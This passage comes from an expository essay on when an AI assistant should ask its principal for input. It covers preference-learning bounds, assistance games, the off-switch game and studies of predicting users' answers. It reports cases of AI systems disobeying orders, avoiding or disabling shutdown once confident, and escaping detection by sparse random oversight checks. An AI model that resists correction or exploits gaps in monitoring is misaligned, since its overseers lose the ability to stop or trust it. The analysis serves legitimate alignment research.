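With complete demonstrations, higher standards add relatively few corrections. With ten features, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit by less than half, from 1,064 to 1,571. Doubling the stakes in the lunch example roughly doubled the number of questions, because exceptions in that example were random, whereas Amin and colleagues assume that every choice follows exactly from one set of weights.

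Adding features can require many more corrections. If the assistant starts by booking travel and then takes on hiring, it needs weights for experience, salary and references as well as for price and comfort. Doubling the number of features d from 10 to 20 at ε = 0.1 multiplies d² log(d/ε) by about 4.6. With the constants included, the limit rises by a factor of about 4.1, from 1,064 to 4,356. An assistant that has almost stopped needing corrections may therefore need many more when its job broadens.

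Much of that increase comes from the ellipsoid method. An assistant could instead keep the exact set of remaining weights and act on its centre of gravity. Each mistake would then remove at least 37% of the set, however many features there were, by a theorem Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960. The rest of the argument still holds and gives a limit of about 80 mistakes for ten features and 160 for twenty. However, centres of gravity are slow to compute. No method can avoid the doubling, since the lower bound also grows in proportion to d.

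In the model, each feature counts for the same amount whatever the others are, so a preference that depends on a combination of features needs an extra feature. If a principal cares about speed only on work trips, for example, the assistant has to treat "fast and for work" as a feature of its own. Ten features can form 45 pairs, so adding a feature for every pair raises d to 55 and the ellipsoid limit to about 35,000.

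The assistant must also know in advance which features matter. If the principal avoids an airline because of how it treats its staff, and no feature records this, the corrections will seem to contradict one another. The guarantee also fails if the preferences change, since the assistant may already have discarded the weights that are now correct. The guarantee counts an irreversible mistake the same as any other.

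### Counting the loss instead of the corrections

Several results from 2026 put an upper limit on regret, the total harm from mistakes, in a similar problem called online inverse linear optimization. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes it as learning a person's internal preferences from their choices among the available options. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) compare the learner to a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior doctor chooses, without hearing the reasons.

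The method keeps the total shortfall of its recommendations below 13√d over any number of patients. No method can guarantee less than √d, so only the constant can be improved. But the senior doctor still decides every case, and saves no time until someone decides to trust the recommendations.

In this model, the overall strength of the person's preferences has a fixed maximum, regardless of the number of features. Doubling d from 10 to 20 therefore raises the limit by only 41%. In the worst case behind the √d minimum, the learner faces d choices, each depending on a different feature, and can only guess. It makes d/2 mistakes on average, and each causes a loss of 2/√d. With twice as many features, it makes twice as many mistakes, but each does 29% less harm. A principal who gives the assistant a broader job might therefore have to make twice as many corrections to prevent only 41% more harm,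 and could reasonably leave some mistakes uncorrected.

Total loss can stay finite even if the mistakes continue forever, provided they shrink quickly enough. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reached the same √d growth a little earlier with a much slower method, and notes that the guarantee does not ensure a finite number of wrong recommendations.

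Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, limits the number of mistakes by assuming that the person's choices are clear-cut, meaning that under at least one set of weights, the chosen option always beats the alternatives by at least γ. One of the methods then makes at most 2L²D²/γ² mistakes, where L and D measure how far apart the options and the possible weights can be, respectively. If L and D are both 1 and γ is 0.1, the limit is 200. The formula does not include the number of features, so a broader job need not bring more corrections if the choices remain equally clear.

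For general problems with whole-number options, such as how many of each item to order, the margin that Kitaoka can guarantee shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows, and the limit on mistakes grows exponentially. The limit grows much more slowly for simpler choices, such as picking a fixed number of items from a list.

Kitaoka and Sakaue both assume that the person always chooses the best option. Gupta and colleagues assume only that the person's choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation, and they measure the recommendation's shortfall against that choice. A busy principal could meet this condition without always finding the best option, but would violate it by replacing a good recommendation with a worse one.

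## Assistance games, where deference fades with uncertainty

An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and an assistant share a goal that only the human knows. The assistant can choose when to get help, unlike Amin and colleagues' assistant, whose principal checks every plan and corrects the bad ones.

At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the current situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ (theta) stands for whatever the human wants. The human knows θ, while the assistant has only a probability for each possible θ. Together they try to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

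E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

The sum runs over the steps t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. The model is also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

Designers don't have to program the assistant to ask questions. If the shared reward accounts for the time a question takes, the assistant gains by asking whenever the answer is worth more than that time, as in the lunch example. The assistant can also learn without asking, because the principal's actions depend on θ. For example, a principal who looks up restaurants near the station gives the assistant a hint about which hotel to book.

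In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) contrast assistance games with the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards single replies that people rate highly. They argue that this training discourages clarifying questions, since a question rarely looks like a good answer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which earns U, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also request approval by announcing the action and waiting, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

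A human who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human, the robot gets the better of acting and switching off, which is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The table shows its value for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The last column is for a human who, unlike the perfect human, makes mistakes, mostly on close calls, approving an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time.

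| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from deferring, human never errs | Gain from deferring, human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.23 |

In the original game, waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, so with a perfect human the robot should wait even if it gains only 0.004. If each consultation reduces the payoff by 0.05, the robot defers when the standard deviation is 2 and acts alone when it is 0.5. It switches at a standard deviation of about 0.85, where the action still has a 12% chance of being harmful.

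When the robot expects the action to be good, Δ is the chance of harm times the average harm, which corresponds to e × L in the lunch example. That product is 31% times 1.28 at a standard deviation of 2, and about 2% times 0.19 at 0.5. Learning shrinks both factors, so a fourfold drop in uncertainty cuts the gain by a factor of more than 90. The case for front-loading therefore looks even stronger than in the lunch example, where L stayed at 20 minutes.

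But approval requests fade in this game only because their sole purpose is to inform the robot, rather than to make someone accountable, for instance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that knows exactly what the human wants could still need the human, who may know something about the world that the robot doesn't. An assistant might correctly predict that its principal would like a supplier's terms but not know that the supplier went bankrupt this morning.

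The last column has negative numbers because the human's decision is binding. A mistaken refusal blocks a good action, and a confident robot expects most refusals to be mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. With a clarifying question, the assistant can discount a bad answer, so asking can't be worse on average than not asking, before counting the principal's time. A confident assistant with a fallible principal therefore has two reasons to stop requesting approval, since it would learn little from the answer and the principal might wrongly veto a good action.

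*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a human with limited rationality. It proves that a robot in this setting leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper defers repeated interaction, the case that matters most for a long relationship, to later work.

Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as unsure as its evidence warranted. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

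### When disobedience helps

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets that uncertainty shrink as the robot learns. At every step the human gives an order, which is usually but not always the best one, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot infers from past orders how much the human cares about each feature of an option, then picks the option that is best according to that estimate.

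Milli and colleagues track obedience, the probability that the robot follows the current order, and the autonomy advantage, how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would by following the order. They prove that a robot with a correct model and the best possible policy never has a negative advantage, and that it obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes.

In simulations with ten options and ten features, the robot's obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only correct orders. Its advantage rose to the maximum possible. Humans who gave worse orders eventually gained more from this, but the gain took longer because poor orders are poor evidence of what someone wants.

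For a personal assistant, that would mean not booking the 9 a.m. flight that a tired principal has ordered for an 8 a.m. meeting. Most people would want the assistant to check first, but the robot in this model can't ask whether an order was a mistake. Milli and colleagues measure obedience and reward, not how often the robot consults the human. The human also gives as many orders at the end as at the start, so the results show that the principal's input loses influence over time, but not that the principal does less work.

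The robot's model can be wrong, however. Suppose it scores hotels by a weighted sum of price and comfort, and has to choose between a cheap basic hotel, a middling one and an expensive comfortable one, with price and comfort values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle hotel always scores 0, and one of the others scores more unless all three tie. If the principal orders the middle hotel because the company caps reimbursement, the robot will never follow the order, however often the principal repeats it.

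In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards more complex models. However, more features can take more corrections to learn, as in Amin and colleagues' method.

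### Sure of the wrong thing

An assistant uses its own beliefs to calculate the gain from asking, so if it is confident in false beliefs, it will conclude that it should not ask. Missing features are one case of this more general worry.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm a small programming error can do. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, someone has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the assistant thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. Learning θ perfectly would not help, because the mistake is in the formula that uses θ.

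In 5% of cases, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome earns more than 2, the human loses on average whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown button doesn't change this if the assistant may decline to shut down. If the programmers make shutdown binding, the human can order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average.

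That works only if the assistant can't avoid situations in which the button is available. If it can, a faulty assistant will avoid them, and the loss returns. Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes a working assistant shut down too, so the human gets nothing. A reward exactly equal to what it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button leaves the assistant slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit.

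Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls its version of the objection the problem of fully updated deference. MIRI was replying to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which favours assistance games. The group hopes that an AI uncertain about its goal will accept correction, because people know something about that goal that it doesn't. But the same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to learn what people know, and once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer. If its designers gave it the wrong set of possible goals, it becomes confident in one of those and stops accepting correction.

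Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it might ask people about colours for a while and then never ask them anything again. Its query rate alone would not distinguish it from an assistant that had correctly learned what its principal wanted.

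Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this. In their game, the human can inform the robot only by pressing the switch. They note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

### The replies

Defenders of assistance games can reply that an assistant should stop deferring once it knows its principal's preferences. If it has learned them correctly, further questions waste the principal's time, and obeying every order would mean repeating the principal's mistakes. On this view, the complaint is about assistants that are wrong about their goal, which are dangerous under any design.

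That answers part of the objection, but the answer depends entirely on getting the model right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that the standard models of how people's behaviour reflects their goals are wrong in most applications. It cites experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors about those goals, though the errors shrank as the model improved. So a decent model may be enough for low-stakes errands, but an assistant that stops listening altogether needs a much better one.

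Milli and colleagues propose a way to catch a bad model early. Their robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it works out the weights that would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have followed the order under those weights. A robot with a good model would nearly always have followed it. If the robot often would not have, its model is missing something, and it obeys every order from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were.

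Carey describes an assistant that would pass this check and still fail. Its code treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human always chooses the good action, the assistant records a correct prediction each time, and after the trial period it performs the bad action forever. An email assistant that confused "archive" with "delete" would behave like this. The check also happens only once, at the start, so the first ten orders would not reveal a missing feature that first matters in the third year, when the principal begins to travel with a child.

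Carey proposes making shutdown independent of the assistant's beliefs. A small, separate module, simple enough for programmers to verify, would detect shutdown commands and override everything else. The assistant would need some small incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even if much of the rest of its code was wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but doesn't construct one.

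Under this proposal, an assistant could ask less and less and still be easy to stop, because a working off switch takes none of the principal's attention until the principal uses it. That would make fading deference somewhat less dangerous. But somebody still has to notice when something is going wrong, and a principal who hears from the assistant only twice a year may miss it.

### Learning a goal by watching

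Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

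Their program, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by planning ahead. Planning is harder here because the assistant isn't told the goal or what the person will do next. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both from everything that has happened so far, and uses the predictions to plan.

The assistant's behavior changes as it infers more about the house. At first, it digs out the foundation that the person has outlined, which requires little knowledge of the plan. Later, it infers the shape of the roof from the person's first blocks and finishes the roof while the person builds elsewhere. In one example, it builds the walls too high. The person breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks itself.

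AssistanceZero cut the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break from 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut the number only to 241. In a study with 16 people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

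In a smaller test, an assistant with a record of the game so far contributed about 25% of the house, while a version without that record contributed roughly nothing. So most of the assistant's usefulness came from learning about the goal during the game.

The experiments do not measure questions, because the assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The count of the person's actions combines ordinary building with corrections, so it doesn't show whether corrections became rarer as the house went up. And since each simulated game begins with a new house, the results show learning within one job, not over months of working for the same person.

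Another algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues tried learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points. An assistant like that needs hardly any correcting, but the person has to build almost the whole house, so a low number of corrections doesn't show that an assistant is helping.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game, with chat messages as the actions. Such an assistant could ask questions, and would have an incentive to when a task was too complex to describe in a message or two. They have not yet tested this. A test would come closer than the Minecraft game to showing how an assistant's questions change as it learns the user's preferences.

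### A goal that changes every round

In the games so far, θ stays fixed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let it vary from round to round. In each round, the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees only the human's action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

For example, a principal might want calls put through on some mornings but not others, and close the office door on the quiet days. The assistant gradually learns that a closed door means no calls. It never learns whether tomorrow will be a quiet day, so it has to look at the door every morning. In this model, the two players learn a shared code, and the human has to keep using it for as long as θ keeps changing. This takes no extra effort if the principal would close the door anyway, but if the principal has to send a message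 each morning, the need for consultation doesn't fade.

The standard that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use for success is assistance regret. They look back over all T rounds and find the best fixed pair of policies, one that tells the human what to do for each θ and one that tells the assistant how to respond to each human action. The regret is a fraction α of what that pair would have earned, minus what the players actually earned:

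α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (actual reward)

Their algorithms work with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Total regret then grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero, but slowly. Making the guaranteed shortfall ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a codebook at the start, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and the same reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds. This is a reason for some consultation up front, even when the preferences won't last.

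An assistant that meets the 63% standard could still fall more than a third short of the best fixed pair forever. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

θ may change every round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before the game begins. A principal who becomes wary of phone calls because the assistant put through a bad one breaks this condition, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning then faces fundamental limits. Their model has no separate action for asking, and their results don't measure how many questions the assistant asks. The assistant does learn the reward from each round, which somebody may have to tell it outside the model.

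### One move that settles the goal

If the human chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, a single action can sometimes reveal the human's preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small tower. Two blocks remain, and the human moves first. Goal A requires both blocks at the side, while goal B requires one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

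The standard robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone, so that someone who wants A always places a block at the side and someone who wants B does so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, seeing the human choose the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 20% rises only to 33%, so the robot still treats B as more likely and puts the last block on top, which builds B. If the human places the first block on top to object, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also builds B.

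So whenever b is below one third, a human who wants A can't get it, whatever they do. The robot considers the true goal possible but is a bit too sure of the other one. Its model has no missing features and its code has no sign error, so this is a much more ordinary way for an assistant to become impossible to correct than Carey's example, at least in the short term.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human is thinking about how the robot will respond. A human who wants B would do better to place the first block on top, because even the standard robot would then be certain of B. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the human wants A. If the human reasons perfectly, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one move, whatever probability above zero it initially gave that goal. Signalling takes no extra moves, since the move that identifies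 each goal is also a correct step towards building it.

It works less well with careless humans. Suppose b is 20% and the human imagines the standard robot as somewhat erratic. By Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas, a human who picks the better of two moves 99% of the time when they differ by one point raises the probability of A to about 71%, which is enough for the robot to build the right thing. A human who picks the better move only 73% of the time raises it to about 31%, and the robot still builds the wrong thing.

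The guarantee also covers only games in which every goal has its own identifying move and that move carries no penalty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave the case where one move fits several goals for later work. They measure the robot's beliefs after the human's move but not its questions, since it can't ask any. In this example, asking "Both at the side?" would serve the same purpose, even with a human who has never thought about how robots interpret blocks.

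## Predicting the principal's answer instead of asking

The block-building robot had to see its human make a move before it knew which tower to build. An assistant that already understood people well might have predicted the move. If it could also predict its principal's answers about flights, lunches and suppliers, it would rarely need to ask even in the first week, so that need could not shrink much as it learned the principal's preferences.

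### A question asked once in 100,000 times

Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of intent alignment, has described an arrangement of this kind, which he calls a human in the counterfactual loop. The assistant acts on what the principal would have said, and only very rarely finds out what the principal does say:

1. When the assistant needs the principal's judgement, it flips a coin weighted to come up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
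2. On heads, it explains the situation to the principal and asks for a judgement, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. On tails, it doesn't ask.
4. Either way, it predicts what the principal would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

The principal's rare real answers show how accurate the assistant's predictions are and help to train later ones. The assistant must not be able to foresee the coin toss that decides whether to ask the principal, or it could predict well in the cases the principal sees and badly in the rest.

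This assistant's query rate would never fall, but only because it starts near zero. It would ask a question about once every 50 days if it made 2,000 decisions a day, and once every five and a half years if it made 50 a day.

Asking occasionally and predicting the other answers could work better than asking every time. A principal who gets one question every few weeks can spend an afternoon on it, so the assistant learns to predict a considered judgement instead of a hurried one. Any failure is then either a wrong prediction or a mistake the principal would have made too. But a predicted "yes" can't replace actual approval when the purpose of asking is to hold someone accountable.

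One of Christiano's two reasons for not reducing the chance of consultation to zero is that the person needs practice, since someone consulted once a century may have forgotten what to do. He thinks this requires very little consultation, because one person could oversee thousands of machines and carefully review a few decisions a day. The principal of a single personal assistant can't pool practice across machines this way, and might lose track of what the assistant does between questions.

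The other reason to ask is to get training data. A good predictor needs few direct answers, because it can learn from other things people say. If someone asks movers to be careful with some boxes, the predictor can infer that this person would object to any plan that involves dropping them. A weak predictor may need regular answers, though many similar systems could share them. Shared answers help predict preferences that people have in common, but other people's answers won't reveal that one principal can't stand a particular supplier.

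### How long a rare mistake can hide

Christiano also posed a difficulty with such schemes as an open problem. In it, a system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a human would say, and the human has time to answer only one. A day goes well only if every prediction is acceptable.

Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 predictions a day, and each fails independently with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The chance that a day passes without a failure is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of days contain at least one. If the human checks one random prediction a day, they find a failure about once every 100,000 days (274 years), and about 63,000 of those days will have contained at least one failure.

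A clean record is therefore weak evidence. After three years of daily checks without a failure, the human can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 365 predictions fail, which still allows 270 failures a day.

In this calculation, the predictor never improves. Christiano's own version lets it learn and measures its errors in bits. A predictor falls one bit short when it gives the true answer half the probability that a good enough predictor would have given it. He supposes that the system can fall at most 10 bits short in total over all the answers it is trained on, and that its predictions on a bad day fall short by a combined total of at least one bit. A random check captures on average only a hundred-thousandth of that day's shortfall. The system could therefore go through as many as a million bad days, or about 2,700 years, before it had learned enough from the checks.

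### Checking where the candidates disagree

The human can do far better by choosing what to check. Suppose the system keeps a list of 1,000 candidate predictors, one of which is right. If all the remaining candidates agree on every question on a given day, every prediction that day is right and the check doesn't matter. Otherwise, the human answers a question on which they disagree, and the answer eliminates at least one candidate. The system can therefore make wrong predictions on at most 999 days, however many questions it answers each day.

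For example, two candidates might differ only on how to treat one message in 100,000. Random checks would take 100,000 days on average to reach it, while a search for disagreements would find it on the first day it appeared. The worst case is still slow. As with the one welcome sales caller among 200, if each of 1,000 candidates makes a single odd prediction that no other candidate makes, no method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days.

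*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops the idea for an assistant that imitates its principal. The assistant keeps the few candidate models that best fit the principal's past choices, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the principal with the remaining probability. If one model assigns an 80% probability to the principal accepting a lunch invitation and another assigns 60%, the assistant accepts with probability 60%, declines with probability 20%, and asks with probability 20%. If both assign 70%, the assistant doesn't ask, because the models agree, even though the principal's choice is hard to predict.

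In their example, the assistant recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million candidate models of the employee who normally makes the recommendations. Over 20 runs, it consulted the employee about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation in three eighths of those steps, so it consulted the employee on roughly 4% of its recommendations.

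Cohen and colleagues also prove that the chance of asking tends to zero over time. The proof limits the sum of the cubes of that chance over all steps, which allows the questions to go on forever if they become rare enough. With the settings of the restaurant example, and all candidates equally likely at first, the limit is about 10^50, so the theorem does not guarantee the small number of questions seen in the simulation. The theorem also requires the true model to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

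A neural network has no such list to inspect. Christiano considered having an opaque predictor look for questions that it would answer badly, but it may score badly either because it has too little information about the principal or because the principal accepts lunches on a whim. In the second case, even a perfect predictor would often be wrong, and further questions would be wasted.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial way to distinguish real variation in people's answers from gaps in what a model has learned. The method trains a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, showing it the first before it predicts the second. If the model has already learned how often people give each answer, seeing the first shouldn't change its prediction of the second, so a change means it had more to learn. The paper proves that a model trained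 well enough in this way can estimate how much it has left to learn. The method outperformed earlier ones on ambiguous images, artificial language tasks and navigation.

This is harder with a single principal, who will usually remember their first answer if asked the same question twice. Another option is to train several networks and ask the principal when their predictions differ, as some robotics researchers have done. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, in which case the assistant won't ask. A method that reliably finds an opaque predictor's worst errors would make Christiano's coin much safer to use.

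### What a language model knows about one person

Language models learn a lot about people from their training data, so they are the obvious candidates for predicting a principal's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models predict particular individuals' answers. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances and other topics, and asked it to predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. In the table, accuracy falls as predictions get further from the real answers, so being one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the model tells people apart.

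| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from predicting what people in general would say. The 500 answers helped the model rank people, but hardly brought its predictions closer to what each person said.

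Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these predictions together with three other datasets. In all four, guessing the average human answer for everybody beat the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This result shows how little the model's knowledge of the individual was adding, although an assistant often couldn't guess the average itself because it would need other people's answers to the same question.

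In one of the datasets, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues separate lasting differences between people from chance variation. Most of the lasting differences were specific to a question, like one person's unusual fondness for jazz. The language model captured about 10% of these question-specific differences, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. For this kind of preference, asking the person once predicts their answer far better than a long record of their answers to other questions.

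The model captured about a quarter of these differences on questions about government policy, but less than 1% on the other questions. None of the other models tested on the 19 studies, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better than GPT-4.1. Part of the problem was how the models used the records, because a simple statistical method extracted two to three times as much from them once it could also learn from other people's answers.

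Permission decisions are closer to an assistant's daily work. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which of their data an agent could share in various imagined tasks, then tried to predict their decisions. Using only a participant's background and attitudes, the system was right 66.9% of the time. Always allowing the request would have been right 69.3% of the time, but it would have shared everything people wanted to withhold, whereas the system shared 30.6% of it.

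Accuracy rose to 77.7% with a record of the person's decisions on one to four tasks, and to 85.1% with the full record of up to 16 tasks. The early answers helped most, as the front-loading view predicts. But when Wu and colleagues let the system decide only where it was very confident, it handled 25.9% of requests and still got about one in 18 of those wrong. They had also excluded every decision that a participant wasn't willing to make permanent, which probably made the rest easier to predict. Christiano's scheme would need a much better predictor to act alone 99.999% of the time.

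### When a model asks only a little

If a language model can't predict a user's preferences from general knowledge, it might be able to after asking a couple of questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of problems in maths, science, logic and social reasoning. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or sympathy it should contain.

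Each model answered first without knowing anything about the user, again after being told to find out the user's preferences within five turns of conversation, and a third time with the full list of preferences. Li and colleagues scored the second answer from 0, if it suited the user no better than the first, to 100, if it suited them as well as the third.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29.0%, the score was below zero, so trying to personalize made the answers worse on average. (This is a share of combinations, not of users or conversations.) The best combination scored 40 and the worst −50. The models averaged only about 1.5 questions per conversation, and they often changed parts of the answer that had already suited the user.

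Models that asked more questions tended to do better, but making them ask more did not reliably help. When the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, more questions improved the answers on social reasoning but made them worse on maths and science. The models were from 2025 or earlier and the users were simulated, so newer models with real people might do better. Still, a model that asks one question and misuses the answer can easily do worse than the generic answer, which is a guess at what most people want.

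An assistant can learn much more from a few questions if it knows which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns such patterns from other users' complete preferences. After each answer, the system revises its predictions about everything it hasn't asked about, then picks the question that should improve those predictions most.

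On four of the *PrefDisco* tasks, the system's answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by trial and error to ask questions. It also needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions. The part that learned the patterns had about 12,000 parameters, against 8 billion in the other model, so knowing the right patterns mattered more than size. But the system still had to ask questions, because each user cared about only two to four of the possible preferences. Bose and colleagues also point out that even a familiar user's preferences are unknown on a new kind of task.

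### Whose questions prior knowledge saves

An assistant that fills gaps with the most common preference will usually be right about people with common preferences. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a simple model to show what happens to everyone else. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes on n matters, such as whether to choose the expensive or cheap option for each part of a holiday. On any matter, a user departs from their group's taste with probability p. The assistant may ask about k matters and guesses the rest. A user gains one point for each correct guess and nothing for a matter they had to answer themselves, so the score is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses.

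Suppose there are six matters, nine users in ten belong to the majority, and everyone shares their group's taste. If the assistant doesn't ask, each majority user scores 6 and each minority user scores 0, for an average of 5.4. A single question would reveal the user's group, and everyone would score 5. Asking would lower the average because, in every ten users, nine would each lose one point and the tenth would gain five.

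The value-of-information rule leads to the same decision because it starts from a 10% chance of guessing wrong. That figure is accurate for the population, but in every ten people, the guess is always right for nine and always wrong for one. Park and colleagues conclude that minority users are "systematically under-served", even when their preferences would be easy to learn.

The best number of questions changes if the assistant's designers care more about badly served users. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out each person's two favorites, and each question took 0.3 points off the score. Four questions gave the highest average score. With a strong preference for equality, the best number rose to nine, and with an even stronger one, the assistant should have asked about all ten kinds. But more concern for equality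 doesn't always mean more questions. When a question takes off as many points as a correct guess earns, asking everything leaves all users equal at zero, and in the two-group model the best number eventually falls again as concern for equality grows.

Both exercises cover one task for each user, but a personal assistant can reuse the answers. In the six-matter example, a question is worth asking, on average, once its answer helps with more than ten matters. An assistant might handle that many in a few days, so it should ask early whether its principal is typical. This works less well for people who are unusual in only one or two respects, because no single answer reveals which ones. It also works less well for decisions whose importance the assistant doesn't recognise.

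People whose choices vary from one part of life to another are also hard to predict. In the permissions study by Wu and colleagues, the system predicted the easiest fifth of users with 97.6% accuracy and the hardest fifth with 69.7%. One participant readily shared data about travel, health and their home, but mostly refused to share data about finance, shopping and social life. The system was right about this person only 49% of the time, apparently because it applied what it had learned in one area to the others. Peng and colleagues found that their predictions were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

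An assistant that relied on such knowledge might ask all its principals equally few questions in the first week. This would save principals with typical preferences the trouble of answering, but the others would have to supply the same information later, through corrections, or put up with mistakes that a question would have prevented.

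## When the principal's preferences change

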